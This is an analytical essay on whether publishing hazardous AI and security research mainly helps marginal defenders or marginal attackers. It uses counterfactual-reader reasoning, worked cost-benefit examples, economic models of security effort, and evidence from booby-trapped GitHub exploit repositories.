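# Whether the marginal readers of hazardous AI research are mostly defenders or attackers

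## What the dispute is about and who counts as a marginal reader

Hazardous AI research is work on artificial intelligence whose findings, code, data or trained models could help someone cause harm, even if the researchers meant well. For example, a program that searches software for flaws may be meant to help companies repair them, but a criminal can use it to choose a target. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses this example to warn that research meant for protection may add to the danger. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) gave the name "information hazard" to any risk that comes from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it.

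AI researchers have disagreed about how much hazardous AI research to publish since at least February 2019, when OpenAI held back the full version of its text generator GPT-2. Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much openness in science is worth for its own sake. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, suspect that most of it stems from more specific beliefs, such as whether restricting a release would hinder misuse.

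The marginal readers of a published result are the people who would not otherwise have had it. Publication affects security mainly through them, because it changes little for everyone else. One camp thinks these readers are mostly small defenders: students, small companies, smaller governments and open-source maintainers (the programmers, often volunteers, who look after freely shared software). These defenders have few security staff and little privileged access. The other camp thinks the defenders who matter learn such results privately, so publication mainly helps weak attackers.

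The question covers only security. Openness also speeds up science, contributes to economic growth and lets outsiders see what goes on inside AI laboratories. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020), which supplied much of the vocabulary for the question, deliberately leaves out those benefits. So other reasons to publish could outweigh even a firm finding that marginal readers are mostly attackers.

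### An invented paper and its readers

Suppose a university group trains a language model to study software updates. When a software maker releases an update, the model compares the old program with the new one and identifies the flaw that the update repairs. It then writes exploit code, a working program that takes advantage of the flaw, which can be used against any customer who hasn't installed the update. The group publishes a paper describing the idea, along with the code and the model's weights (the numbers learned in training, which are needed to run the model). Such a paper would have familiar kinds of readers.

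| | Wants to attack | Wants to protect |
|---|---|---|
| Would have the method without the paper | An intelligence service with its own AI researchers | A large software company with its own AI researchers |
| Can use the method, but would not have had it | A ransomware gang with two good programmers; a second-rank state hacking unit | The maintainer of a popular open-source library; a small country's cyber agency; a graduate student |
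| Cannot use the method even with the paper | A teenager with a grudge and no training | The only IT employee of a small hospital |

An attacker is anyone who uses the knowledge to cause harm on purpose. A defender is anyone who uses it to protect systems or people, including by fixing software that others depend on. If the maintainer of a software library changes how it ships updates, thousands of companies are safer even though their staff never saw the paper. Both words describe what someone does with the knowledge, so one person can be both. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *What Victims Take Away*, found that players of an online hacking game did both, repairing their defences and reusing the attacks that had beaten them.

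The marginal readers of the invented paper are the gang, the hacking unit, the maintainer, the small agency and the student. The intelligence service and the software company may well read it first and most closely, but they aren't marginal readers because they would have had the knowledge even without publication. Shevlane and Dafoe call this counterfactual possession.

Shevlane and Dafoe list three ways an attacker might get a paper's hazardous knowledge without the paper: discovering it independently, learning it from other attackers, or reading it in a later paper by somebody else. They argue that researchers should ignore the third when deciding whether to publish. Researchers often justify a risky paper by saying that another group will soon publish the same result, but if every group reasons this way, the result gets published whether or not anyone thinks it should be. Shevlane and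 Dafoe say a researcher should instead ask which decision they would want the whole field to adopt. Under this rule, more people count as marginal readers, attackers and defenders alike. Someone who would have read a rival paper three months later is hardly a marginal reader of this one, but does count as marginal when the question is whether the whole field should publish the result.

Defenders can also discover a result themselves, and they can often learn of it through a private channel, which is any arrangement that gives chosen defenders knowledge or tools that the public gets later or never. Anthropic's Project Glasswing is a recent example. The oldest form in computer security is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder of a flaw tells those who can fix it and publishes after an agreed delay. Another form is managed access, in which a holder of sensitive material releases it only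 to applicants whose identity and purpose it has checked. If the university group had warned the big software makers six months before publishing, those companies would not have been marginal readers, even without AI researchers of their own, but the student still would have been.

### The Goldilocks zone

The more able a reader is, the more likely they are to be able to apply a result, and the more likely they are to have found it without the paper. The second likelihood starts to rise only at a higher level of ability. Publication therefore makes the most difference to readers who can already use the result but could not yet have produced it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range the Goldilocks zone of capability.

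The zone's position depends on the kind of knowledge. In what they call the "Einstein case", only a handful of the world's best scientists could have made the discovery. Independent discovery then hardly matters, and the zone extends to the most skilled readers, so even the intelligence service and the large software company learn something from the paper. Their opposite extreme is the "script kiddie" case, named after the security slang for people who run other people's attack programs but can't write their own. Here the knowledge takes almost no skill to apply, as with good exploit code for some software flaws, and the zone extends to the least skilled readers. The teenager is now a marginal reader, and the hospital's IT employee may be one too, if the same program can test the hospital's machines.

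A single AI publication usually contains several kinds of knowledge, each with its own marginal readers. A strong insight matters most to able people who nearly had it themselves. Bostrom's idea hazard is the purest case, a general idea without details that may be all a "suitably prepared developer" needs. Code matters more to weaker readers, since able ones could rebuild it from the paper. Weights matter to those who could not pay to train the model, though they would still need money to run a very large one. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, a newsletter essay about Anthropic's Mythos model and its hacking abilities, points out that far fewer actors could get the hardware to run such a model than could download it.

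Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019) draw similar distinctions among attackers in *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*. Finished software that anyone can misuse helps adversaries with minimal skill or only a weak wish to do harm. Detailed outputs such as models, training data or code help adversaries who have some skill but lack good researchers. Publicity alone helps people who had not realised that a technology could serve their aims.

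A group can therefore change who its marginal readers are by choosing what to release. If the hypothetical paper came out without code or weights, the gang might fail to rebuild the model, but so might the graduate student. Shevlane and Dafoe acknowledge that a paper without practical tools is harder for low-capability attackers and defenders alike to apply. They add that the gain in safety may not last, because publication often leads to further work that makes the method easier to use.

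The zone has probably moved since 2020. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI agents (programs in which a language model plans and carries out many steps by itself) can be effective attackers without expert skill, because each attempt costs so little that most can fail. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) takes a June 2026 warning from the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies (those of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) as a sign that barriers for malicious actors are falling. Both suggest that the bottom edge is lower, because a gang that could not follow a hazardous paper could hand it to an agent. But the attacker Zhuo and colleagues have in mind is technically sophisticated and short of labour, so their argument is better support for the claim that attacks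 will get cheaper than for the claim that novices will carry them out. The top edge should be falling as well, because an agent that can find flaws and devise attacks lets more people do without the paper. The size of the zone depends on which edge is falling faster, and nobody seems to have worked that out.

Even a highly capable attacker can be a marginal reader, because one who could have found a method would not necessarily have done so. Bostrom observes that there are countless ways of doing harm, so an adversary faces a huge search for the best one, and that drawing attention to a potent method shortens the search even when the method is already in print. An intelligence service that never thought of looking at software updates is a marginal reader of the invented paper, however skilled it is, and the same is true of the software company. For Shevlane and Dafoe, the value of sounding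 the alarm depends on how many possible weaknesses there are. If many are hidden, learning about a particular one helps a defender a lot, but if there is a single obvious misuse, the alarm is redundant.

### Two claims about the same margin

That complication aside, very capable attackers and defenders are not marginal readers. The attackers would find the result anyway, and the defenders would find it or hear of it privately. The marginal readers are the less capable people on both sides. Much of the dispute comes from applying this reasoning to only one side. People often argue for publishing because serious attackers already know the result, but one could argue equally well for withholding it because serious defenders already know it too. Both arguments leave out the marginal readers.

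The argument that marginal readers are mostly defenders starts with their numbers. "There are far more defenders than attackers," writes Joshua Saxe (2026), formerly AI security tech lead at Meta, in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*. He adds that defenders have more computing hardware and control the software under attack, so they can check it before release. His companion essay, *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, lists the people he means: junior and senior engineers in thousands of company security departments, open-source enthusiasts, graduate students and professors. Saxe notes that an earlier generation of academics did the groundwork on fuzzing, which means feeding a program many odd inputs until it breaks. He says people in security also feared that fuzzing and the attack toolkits Metasploit and Kali Linux would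 help attackers, and that those who argued these tools benefit defenders were right each time.

He also argues that attackers gain little. Skilled teams already break into almost any organisation they choose, so a shortage of new methods does not hold them back. If it did, he argues, AI tools should by now have produced a visible surge in break-ins.

Saxe is writing about access to AI models, and his argument applies only partly to published research. A paper helps only readers with the skill to put it into practice, while a model does much of that work for its user. Many of the defenders Saxe counts lack that skill.

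A case from biology gives the claim some support, and it concerns published research. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) describes how scientists reported a new type of botulinum toxin in 2013 but, with the journal's consent, withheld its genetic sequence because no antitoxin seemed to work against it. This severely limited the number of groups able to develop a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received the bacterial strain and tested it, their results contradicted the finding about antitoxins. Those laboratories were expert defenders, yet they had neither discovered the sequence themselves nor learned it privately, so capable defenders do not always drop out of the group of marginal readers as the theory predicts.

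Shevlane and Dafoe make the best-known case for the opposing claim. First, they say the defenders are in some cases large technology companies such as Facebook, which employed many AI researchers and spent heavily on technical answers to misuse of its platform. For attacks that run over such platforms, these defenders are the people most likely to reach the insight on their own, so they learn little from publication. Second, they argue that attackers should be counted as a whole population. In the debate over machine-written disinformation, people who favoured publishing pointed to state propaganda agencies that could build the technology anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that this may be right, but that many other actors have less talent and less computing power, and the paper makes a difference to them.

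Lewis and colleagues turn the second step into a rule for biology. Sharing results that are easy to find is fine when one expects a few highly sophisticated bad actors, but risky when one expects many unsophisticated ones, since many of them would never have found the results alone. Saxe gives a modern example in the ChinaTalk interview *cyber apocalypse now*, where he doubts how much AI helps the top state hacking programmes and thinks that second- and third-tier ones may gain more. He is again talking about AI tools, but these are the actors who would fall in the Goldilocks zone.

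Shevlane and Dafoe claim less than their followers sometimes do. They qualify their claim with "in some cases", say that who the defenders are varies, and did not measure either population. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research harms security in a significant fraction of cases, but they base this mostly on a different argument, that misuse of AI often exploits human habits, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone, and that habits are harder to fix than software.

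The two claims can also both be true, but of different attacks. When one company controls the defence, as on a social media platform, it can protect everyone if it is well informed, and the ignorance of small defenders does little harm. In the case of the invented paper, the victims are customers who have not installed an update. They are spread over many thousands of organisations, and no large company can install it for all of them. Even in that case, Saxe's head count does not settle the question, because the answer depends on how many defenders and attackers fall inside the zone and how much harm each then prevents or does. In the interview, he describes defenders with very uneven resources. A big financial firm has hundreds of security staff, while a regional hospital network sometimes has one IT person and a colleague who picked up some security. Organisations like the hospital network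 are often the victims, and for a research paper, many of them probably fall below the zone.

### Reading, learning and acting

People arguing about marginal readers tend to conflate three questions: who reads a paper, who learns something new from it, and who then acts on it.

Reading is the easiest to observe and the least informative. A download by the large software company counts the same as one by the student, though only the student didn't already know the material. Download counts also omit people who learn the method without reading the paper, as the gang might a year later from a tool that somebody built with it.

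Measuring what a reader learned from a publication requires comparing what they know after reading it with what they would otherwise have known, which download logs don't record. What a reader learns also depends on the form of the publication. Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether potential attackers follow and understand the scientific literature, and whether the text contains everything needed for the harmful act or only part of it.

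Many people who learn about a harmful method never use it. Ovadya and Whittlestone divide an attacker's path into awareness, deployment and sustained use, with voice cloning as their example. A swindler must first hear of it and believe in it, and perhaps convince a superior. The swindler must then find someone who can run the system and fit it into an existing telephone fraud, and will keep using it only if it makes money. They mention Face2Face, which alters a person's facial expressions on video in real time. It had been public for three years when they wrote, and nobody had turned it into an easy-to-use product. They do not take this as proof of safety, because a method that nobody has yet misused may be far from misuse or may need only one convenient tool before someone misuses it.

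Some defenders also drop out before acting on what they read. Saxe describes security departments with backlogs so large that they have time only for the most obvious risks, and a new paper adds to the backlog. The published literature may not help them much either. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, sorted the works cited in 16 overview papers on AI security and privacy and counted 644 on attacks and 518 on defences, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. Zhang acknowledges that companies build protections they never publish, so the public record probably understates how much defence exists. But the open-source maintainer cannot use these unpublished protections, and may finish the invented paper knowing exactly what the danger is but with no fix to install.

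## Calculating the balance from the mix of readers

One can estimate a paper's effect on security from how many defenders and attackers read it, how many in each group learn something they would not otherwise have known, and how many of those act on it. Multiplying the number who act by the loss each person prevents or causes gives a total for each side.

benefit = defenders who read it × share who are marginal × share of those who act × average loss each prevents

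harm = attackers who read it × share who are marginal × share of those who act × average loss each causes

The net effect is the benefit minus the harm. The following example, for a paper with 10,000 readers, uses invented numbers throughout.

| | Defenders | Attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Readers | 9,900 | 100 |
| Share who are marginal | 50% | 60% |
| Marginal readers | 4,950 | 60 |
| Share of those who act | 2% | 10% |
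| People who act | 99 | 6 |
| Average loss each prevents or causes | $5,000 | $100,000 |
| Total | $495,000 prevented | $600,000 caused |

Publication does $105,000 of net harm, although 99% of all readers and almost 99% of marginal readers are defenders. Even a firm finding that most marginal readers are defenders would therefore not show that publishing is safe.

How many defenders would it take to break even? Averaged over all 100 attackers, including those who learn nothing or do nothing, each attacker causes $6,000 of loss (60% × 10% × $100,000). Each defender, averaged in the same way, prevents $50 (50% × 2% × $5,000). The paper therefore needs 120 defenders for every attacker, and it has 99. In general:

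break-even ratio = (attackers' marginal share × share who act × loss each causes) ÷ (defenders' marginal share × share who act × loss each prevents)

Now suppose that only 30% of the attackers are marginal, because more of them would have found the method anyway. The harm falls to $300,000 and the break-even ratio to 60 to 1. Publication now has a net benefit of $195,000, even though the readers are the same. It becomes net harmful when the attackers' marginal share passes 49.5%, and probably no one could estimate that share so precisely.

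Errors in the estimates also multiply. If the number of attackers, the share who act and the loss each causes could each be anywhere from half to double the figure in the table, the harm could be anywhere from $75,000 to $4.8 million. So the formula is more useful for finding which estimate two people disagree about than for deciding whether to publish a particular paper.

The averages must also be limited to marginal readers. The $100,000 is the average damage for marginal attackers who act, and the average for all attackers could be much higher. Elite attackers may do the most damage, but most are above the Goldilocks zone and don't need the paper. Including their damage would overstate the harm of publishing, just as including the work of large software companies would overstate the benefit.

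### When the contributions don't add up

The formula assumes that every defender prevents the average loss, but some prevent far more or far less. Suppose one of the 99 defenders who act maintains a widely used software library, and her fix saves each of 5,000 users $100, or $500,000 in all. The total benefit rises to $990,000, and publication now does more good than harm. But if a second programmer fixes the same flaw a week later, he adds almost nothing, so multiplying the average by the number of people can also overstate the benefit.

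Attackers also differ in how much effect each one has. One gang can use a method against hundreds of victims, and one programmer can turn it into a tool for other criminals. Shevlane and Dafoe say that sharing among attackers amplifies independent discovery. If attackers share freely, one who finds the method without the paper can pass it to many others, who then aren't marginal readers. But if none of them would have found it on their own, sharing multiplies the harm done by the first one who reads about it.

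The two totals also depend on each other, because a defence prevents losses only if somebody would otherwise have attacked. If some attackers already have the method, the marginal defenders protect themselves against a threat that exists with or without the paper. If no attacker would have had the method without the paper, these defenders can at most undo harm that the paper made possible, apart from any general lessons that help against other attacks. So when the attackers' marginal share falls from 60% to 30% in the example, the harm falls and the benefit should also rise, because more attackers would have had the method anyway and there are more losses to prevent.

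A dispute in software security depended on this point. Anderson and Moore, in *The Economics of Information Security* (2006), report that Rescorla opposed disclosing flaws in programs with very many of them, unless other people were likely to find the same flaws later. Removing one flaw from such a program hardly hinders an attacker, who can find another. Ozment then found that people were likely to rediscover flaws in FreeBSD, a Unix operating system. That strengthens the case for disclosure, although a new AI method may be much harder to rediscover than a software flaw.

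Rare disasters can outweigh everything else in the calculation. If the example also included a 1-in-10,000 chance that somebody uses the paper to cause $10 billion of damage, the expected harm would rise by $1 million, and another 20,000 defenders would have to read the paper to offset it.

But a possible disaster also raises the value of knowledge that helps defenders avert it. Shevlane and Dafoe say that greater potential harm amplifies the effect of disclosure, good or bad. The balance between benefit and harm then depends heavily on whether a workable defence exists. In one of their examples, a researcher showed in 2003 how to derive a building's master key from a single ordinary key. He wrote that no simple or completely effective countermeasure existed short of replacing the whole system of locks. Few owners would do that, even if they read the paper. Uranium enrichment is a more extreme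 case, since the design of a centrifuge doesn't help anyone build better shelters against nuclear weapons.

### Best, total and weakest effort

The value of an additional defender depends on how individual efforts combine. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* analyses three cases that the economist Jack Hirshleifer studied in 1983. In the total effort case, protection depends on the sum of everyone's efforts. In the best effort case, which economists usually call "best shot", it depends on the largest single effort, and in the weakest link case it depends on the smallest.

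Anderson and Moore illustrate the cases with a medieval city. If champions settle disputes by single combat, the city's safety depends on its best knight. In a war of attrition, it depends on the sum of everyone's efforts. In a siege where each family guards one stretch of wall, it depends on the laziest and most cowardly family.

All three cases could apply to the invented paper about software updates. Looking for flaws is close to total effort, since each additional tester may notice something the others missed. Writing a repair is close to best effort, because everybody can use the best one. Installing the repair can be a weakest-link problem inside a connected organisation, where one neglected machine may let the gang into all the others. *The Attack and Defense of Weakest-Link Networks* gives power grids and oil pipelines as further examples, since one failed component may disable the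 whole network.

Saxe's argument that defenders far outnumber attackers is strongest when safety depends on the total effort of all defenders. The opposing claim, that the defenders who matter already know, is strongest when safety depends on the best single effort, because thousands of additional readers add little if a large company would have written the best repair anyway. Neither argument helps much when safety depends on the weakest link, such as a hospital that doesn't read the paper or install the repair.

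Even under total effort, a head count can mislead, because people free-ride. In Varian's model, each person *i* chooses an effort *x*ᵢ to maximise

*v*ᵢ × P(X) − *c*ᵢ × *x*ᵢ

where X is everybody's effort added together, P(X) is the probability that the system works, *v*ᵢ is what a working system is worth to that person, and *c*ᵢ is what a unit of effort costs them. Each additional unit of effort adds less to P than the one before. A person therefore wants total effort to rise until one more unit is no longer worth its cost, and doesn't mind who supplies it. The person with the highest ratio of value to cost wants the highest total. Once that person has supplied it, nobody else has a reason to add anything.

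If all the defenders are alike, doubling their number leaves the total effort unchanged. If some find the work easier than others, a larger group does better, because it is more likely to include somebody who can do it easily. When security depends on the weakest link, a larger group does worse, because it is more likely to include somebody who finds protection very difficult.

A paper with 10,000 readers may help defenders more than one with 100, mainly because the best-placed defender among the 10,000 is likely to be better placed than the best among the 100. The small contributions of many other defenders matter much less. This is still a good reason to publish if nobody can tell beforehand who the best-placed defender is.

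The number of attackers can also be misleading. Chowdhury and Topolyan (2016), in *The Attack-and-Defense Group Contests*, study a contest in which the defenders are only as strong as their weakest member and the attackers are as strong as their best. When all the attackers value winning equally, only one of them is active in the equilibrium that holds up even if players can coordinate, and the rest free-ride. This result would apply to the invented paper if all 60 marginal attackers wanted to bring down the same network. It applies less well to ransomware gangs, because they attack separate victims for separate profits and their damage adds up.

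### What attackers can learn without disclosure

In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, the legal scholar Swire (2004) begins with two slogans that can't both be right everywhere. Computer-security experts say "there is no security through obscurity," while people in the Second World War were warned that "loose lips sink ships." Swire distinguishes the situations where each applies by how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders, which gives four cases.

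| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Helps attackers little | Public Domain | Open Source |
| Helps attackers a lot | Military/Intelligence | Information Sharing |

Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) points out that Swire ranks these effects only as high or low, without numbers. These rankings are enough to recommend openness in the Open Source case and secrecy in the Military/Intelligence case, while in the Public Domain case the choice hardly matters. Much hazardous AI research belongs under Information Sharing, since the same code can be valuable to both attackers and defenders. Both effects rank high in that case, so the rankings don't settle whether to publish, and one needs something like the break-even ratio.

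Swire better explains when attackers would learn a secret anyway. Secrecy works best against a first attack. If attackers can easily and repeatedly probe a defence, and learn something each time, they will discover the secret. Firewalls, mass-market software and encryption methods all face such probing, while an army attacking a base may get only one chance. In the formula, easy and repeated probing lowers the attackers' marginal share.

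The same reasoning should apply to AI systems. Anyone can try thousands of requests on a public chatbot, so a persistent attacker may learn little from a paper about one of its weaknesses. A fraudster who tests a bank's fraud controls risks arrest with each failed attempt, and would gain more from a paper that explains those controls.

Swire says the open-source view assumes that disclosure gives attackers little or no help, tends to improve the design of defences, and spreads effective defences to other people. He argues that secrecy is often more useful than supporters of open source admit, because one or more of these assumptions fails.

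He compares the assumption about attackers to the strongest version of the efficient-market hypothesis in finance, in which prices already reflect all information, public or private. Applied to security, this would mean that attackers already know everything relevant, so their share of the marginal readers is zero. Shostack + Friends Blog disagrees with the comparison and distinguishes three markets for information: public, restricted to official sharing among defenders, and underground. On that account, one must ask both whether somebody already knows a method and how quickly and cheaply weaker attackers could get it through the underground market.

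Swire concludes that disclosure helps defenders most when many third parties use the system, nobody can reach only the friendly ones, and no chain of command can make them put defences in place. An army, by contrast, can identify its own people and give them orders. Small defenders such as hospitals, maintainers of software libraries and small governments fit Swire's description well, because they answer to no common authority and nobody has a complete list of them.

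### Which side uses information better

*Is this Paper Dangerous?* (Shapiro and Siegel, 2010) studies when a government should publish information that terrorists could use. It distinguishes general information, which people can analyse to find unknown weaknesses, from target-specific information, which reveals a weakness the government already knows. The invented paper contains general information because it describes a method for finding flaws, though a list of the flaws found with it would be target-specific.

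Shapiro and Siegel model the release of general information as a search. Both sides look for a limited set of weaknesses, the government to repair them and the terrorists to exploit them, and releasing more information speeds up both searches. If the terrorists search longer, they may find a better target, but they also spend money and give the government time to repair what they might have attacked. At some point they stop and attack the best target they know.

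The result depends mainly on which side searches more efficiently. If the government finds and repairs weaknesses much faster, the terrorists have little reason to keep looking, so they attack early and seldom hit a valuable target. If the terrorists are much better at searching, any release of general information does harm. Between these extremes, the better the government is at using the information, the more it generally gains from publishing it.

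Shapiro and Siegel consider it highly unlikely that terrorists would be much better at searching, partly because small underground groups have hardly any capacity for research. This is harder to assume about criminals who can have an AI agent search for them. Defenders can use agents too, but they must also repair the flaws they find and get the repairs to everyone who needs them. If they do this slowly, they can lose even if they find flaws faster than attackers do.

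One of their cases shows how hard it can be to choose the right defenders in advance. US-VISIT was a fingerprint system meant to stop known terrorists from entering the United States legally. Two researchers, Wein and Baveja, used performance data from a government website to show that terrorists could exploit the system by making their fingerprints harder to read. They also found that taking prints of more fingers from people with poor prints improved the system's performance, even against terrorists who knew exactly how the system worked, and the programme was adopting a version of this remedy. The programme's managers had never thought of the weakness, so they had never sent the data to outside experts who could have found it. They would not have thought to tell Wein and Baveja, who were the marginal defenders in this case.

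For target-specific information, the government has to weigh two effects. Publication makes it more likely that terrorists know about a weakness, but it can also make an attack on it less likely to succeed. In a simplified version with one target, suppose that publication makes certain that the attacker knows. Let *k* be the probability that he knew already, *s* the probability that an informed attack succeeds before publication, and *t* the probability that it succeeds afterwards. The chance of a successful attack is *k* × *s* without publication and *t* with it, so publication helps if

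*t* ÷ *s* < *k*

If there is an 80% chance that the attacker already knew, publication does more good than harm as long as it cuts the attack's chance of success by more than a fifth. If there is only a 10% chance, it has to cut the chance of success by more than nine-tenths. Shapiro and Siegel suggest roughly estimating the chance that the attacker already knew by asking whether an outsider could easily observe the weakness. Anyone can see that trains carry dangerous chemicals close to the US Capitol. Discovering that airport swabs miss a certain class of explosive would take substantial research, so they would keep information about the swabs secret.

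With several targets, protecting one can send the attacker to another, and publication may do harm if the new target is more valuable. Attacks can also shift between private defenders. *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments* adds a "weakest target" game to the three classic cases, to cover threats ranging from insiders to aggressive worms. When criminals choose the easiest victim, a company that reads a paper and protects itself may shift its loss to a neighbour, in which case defenders as a group do not save the full $5,000 that the company saves.

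The formula also leaves out defenders who already know about a danger and do nothing. Many important substations in the American power grid use customised transformers, which can take months to replace. Electricity companies traditionally did not keep spares, because these transformers rarely fail in normal use. According to Shapiro and Siegel, the industry and the Department of Homeland Security became serious about stockpiling spares only after many articles drew attention to the danger. A company that bears only part of the cost of an attack will spend too little on preventing it, and publicity can push it to spend more. Anderson and Moore cite a similar finding by Arora and colleagues that software makers produced fixes faster after public disclosure.

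This weakens the claim that publication adds little because the defenders who matter already know. They may know about a weakness and still need pressure from people who have just learned of it. But creating that pressure may not require publishing the full method. An article can embarrass a power company without explaining how to attack a particular substation, and a research group could warn the public about a weakness without releasing the code that exploits it.

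### One paper or a rule for the whole field

All these estimates change if another group is about to publish the same result. Shevlane and Dafoe's field-wide rule leaves papers in that position out of the calculation. They give little argument for the rule, but the worked example can provide one.

In the version where publication does $105,000 of net harm, if there were also a 90% chance that another group would publish the same result next week, most of the marginal attackers and defenders would get the knowledge anyway. The group's own expected effect would shrink to a tenth, which is still a net harm of $10,500.

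The gain from publishing can outweigh this small harm. If being first is worth $20,000 to the group, it will publish. Other groups in the same position will reason the same way, so one of them will publish and the full $105,000 of harm will follow. A shared rule against publishing would leave everyone better off, even if each group judges its own effect correctly.

The best reply is that no researcher decides for the whole field, so a rule that others ignore can leave publishing to the least careful people. If a rival will publish next week, holding back a paper prevents almost no harm. It may even make things worse if the careful group would have warned software makers first and released a repair with its paper, and the rival will do neither.

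The history of GPT-2 offers some support to both sides. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version of the model to show that a malicious actor could easily do the same, and that withholding the original was therefore futile. If replication was as easy as they claimed, some attackers were not marginal readers, and Shevlane and Dafoe's method fully accounts for this because it still counts independent discovery. But a field-wide rule is meant to govern decisions like the students' choice to publish. Their success showed that OpenAI could not impose such a rule alone, but it did not show that a shared rule would be useless.

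A reasonable compromise is to leave out papers by groups that would follow a common rule and count papers by groups that would not. A company in another country with strong commercial reasons to publish is, for this purpose, much like an attacker who discovers the method alone, because restraint by others won't stop either of them. The rule matters more the more groups would follow it, and they might do so without any law. *Protecting Sensitive Information*, which concerns information useful to terrorists, argues for self-restraint and says that greater discipline doesn't require draconian restrictions on speech.

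The compromise also leads to different answers for different people. A conference or journal sets one policy for many papers, so the field-wide question is close to the one it faces. A single group that knows a careless rival is about to publish has good reason to consider what will happen next week. But it should have evidence about that rival, because anyone can feel that a result is "in the air", and that feeling would justify publishing almost anything.

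Shevlane and Dafoe also want researchers to judge a line of research by what it is likely to lead to, not only by the current paper. When OpenAI held back GPT-2, some critics said its text was too hard to steer to be useful for automated disinformation. Two later models, CTRL and Grover, began to remove this limitation by letting users specify details such as an article's title. An estimate of harm based on GPT-2's limitation would soon have been too low.

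Estimates of benefit can also go out of date. Grover, a generator of fake news, was meant to help people build defences against such text. But when a detector was used to filter Grover's articles, the ones that got through were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of them. Anyone who applies the formula to a line of research therefore has to guess how attackers and defenders will respond to each other, and how soon.

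## What is known about who reads published attack research

Nobody appears to have counted the defenders and attackers among a paper's readers, and the organisations that hold the records seldom release them. arXiv, the website where many AI papers first appear, does not publish download figures for individual papers. GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, shows a project's owner how many people viewed and copied it in the past two weeks, but not who they were. Hugging Face, the main host for AI models and datasets, lets publishers put files behind a request form, and only the publisher sees who applied.

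Those request logs would be the closest thing to a list of who reads hazardous AI research, but they would be biased even if someone released them. Applicants describe themselves, so a criminal who applies will probably claim to be a student, and other criminals won't apply. Both effects would make the readers look more like defenders than they are. The logs would also leave out anyone who got a copy from a successful applicant.

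Stars and forks on GitHub are public signs of interest in a project. A star works like a bookmark, and a fork gives the user their own copy. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026) proposes a popularity metric based on GitHub activity to help decide which software flaws to address first, but it cites a study by He and colleagues that found about 4.5 million suspected fake stars. In *Social Proof is in the Pudding* (2026), researchers artificially raised the stars of some GitHub projects and, in a second experiment, the official download counts of some Python packages. Neither change had much effect on later downloads. Star and download counts can therefore rise without more people using the code.

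A project's stated audience isn't a reliable guide to who uses it either. Masud (2024), in *Unveiling A Hidden Risk*, collected 35,200 GitHub projects described as being for educational purposes only and used ChatGPT to classify their descriptions. ChatGPT labelled 9,294 (about 26%) as malicious, including ransomware and keyloggers (programs that record what someone types). It may have misclassified some, and students do study malware, but the label "educational" is weak evidence that a project's users are students.

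*SourceFinder* (2020) found 18 malware authors on GitHub who used the same names on security forums, including one who promoted a keylogger on a forum called Hack This Site. This shows that some hackers share code in public, but the people who read that code could be quite different.

### Fake exploit code as a sample of readers

The best indirect evidence comes from criminals who target people looking for exploit code. They post a program on GitHub that supposedly exploits a newly announced flaw but actually infects the computer of anyone who runs it with malware. If investigators later obtain the data the malware stole, they can sometimes work out who the victims were.

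These victims are probably closer to being marginal readers than the people in a download log, because someone who searches GitHub for an exploit usually doesn't have one. There are exceptions. *The PoC Pollution Problem* (h0wdy and hrbrmstr, 2025) describes detection engineers, who write the rules that security software uses to recognise attacks, collecting exploit code from GitHub on the morning a flaw becomes public. VulnCheck, which published *Death by 20k PoCs*, has a team that studies public exploits but also writes its own, so it may download exploits it could have written.

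In July 2020, the security researcher Andy Gill put a harmless fake exploit on GitHub. According to *The Day I Trolled The Entire Internet*, his account as reposted by sec.today, he uploaded it four minutes after a security company described a serious flaw in Microsoft's DNS server software. The program played a Rick Astley song and sent Gill a signal. Within days, the project had about 70,000 views and the program had sent more than 1,000 signals.

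That is roughly one signal for every 70 views, but it doesn't mean that one reader in 70 ran the program, because opening an accompanying PDF also sent a signal, and antivirus companies that analysed the files may have triggered some of the others. Gill also reported five potential insider threats (people who might be attacking their own organisation). Five is about half a per cent of 1,000, but it includes only cases that somebody traced. An employee who runs an exploit at work may also be testing the company's own server. The experiment showed that many people run unfamiliar exploit code, but it revealed very little about who they are.

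The victims of a 2024 criminal campaign are better documented. Datadog Security Labs' *Getting a taste of your own medicine* (2024) describes an attacker, which it calls MUT-1244, with 49 booby-trapped GitHub projects. Many posed as exploits for known flaws, and some contained a real exploit with malware hidden in a 45,000-line setup file. The malware sent stolen files to online storage services, and Datadog found the access keys for those services in the code. Datadog concluded that the victims were mostly security researchers, red teamers and other people who wanted exploit code. Red teamers attack an organisation's systems with its permission to find weaknesses, so they count as defenders here.

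Some of the victims were criminals. MUT-1244 obtained more than 390,000 sets of credentials through yawpp, a booby-trapped tool that claimed to check whether login details for WordPress websites worked. Datadog was highly confident that someone else had held the credentials first, probably after getting them illegally. But the large number of credentials doesn't mean that many criminals were involved. Datadog Security Labs' newsletter *Threat Actor Publishing Fake GitHub PoCs, Effective Remote Work Habits* (2025) attributes them to "a malicious actor", and the abstract of the DEF CON talk *Weaponizing Trust* (2025) also refers to one compromised actor. A tool for checking stolen passwords will also attract more criminals than ordinary exploit code does.

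Datadog's findings support the claim that most of the people caught were defenders, but the investigators don't say how many victims belonged to each group. They mention "hundreds" of victims in one place and "dozens" in another. MUT-1244 also sent phishing emails about a fake processor update to academics, using a list of 2,758 addresses taken from arXiv. Any academics who fell for it were not looking for exploit code, so they shouldn't be counted in the sample.

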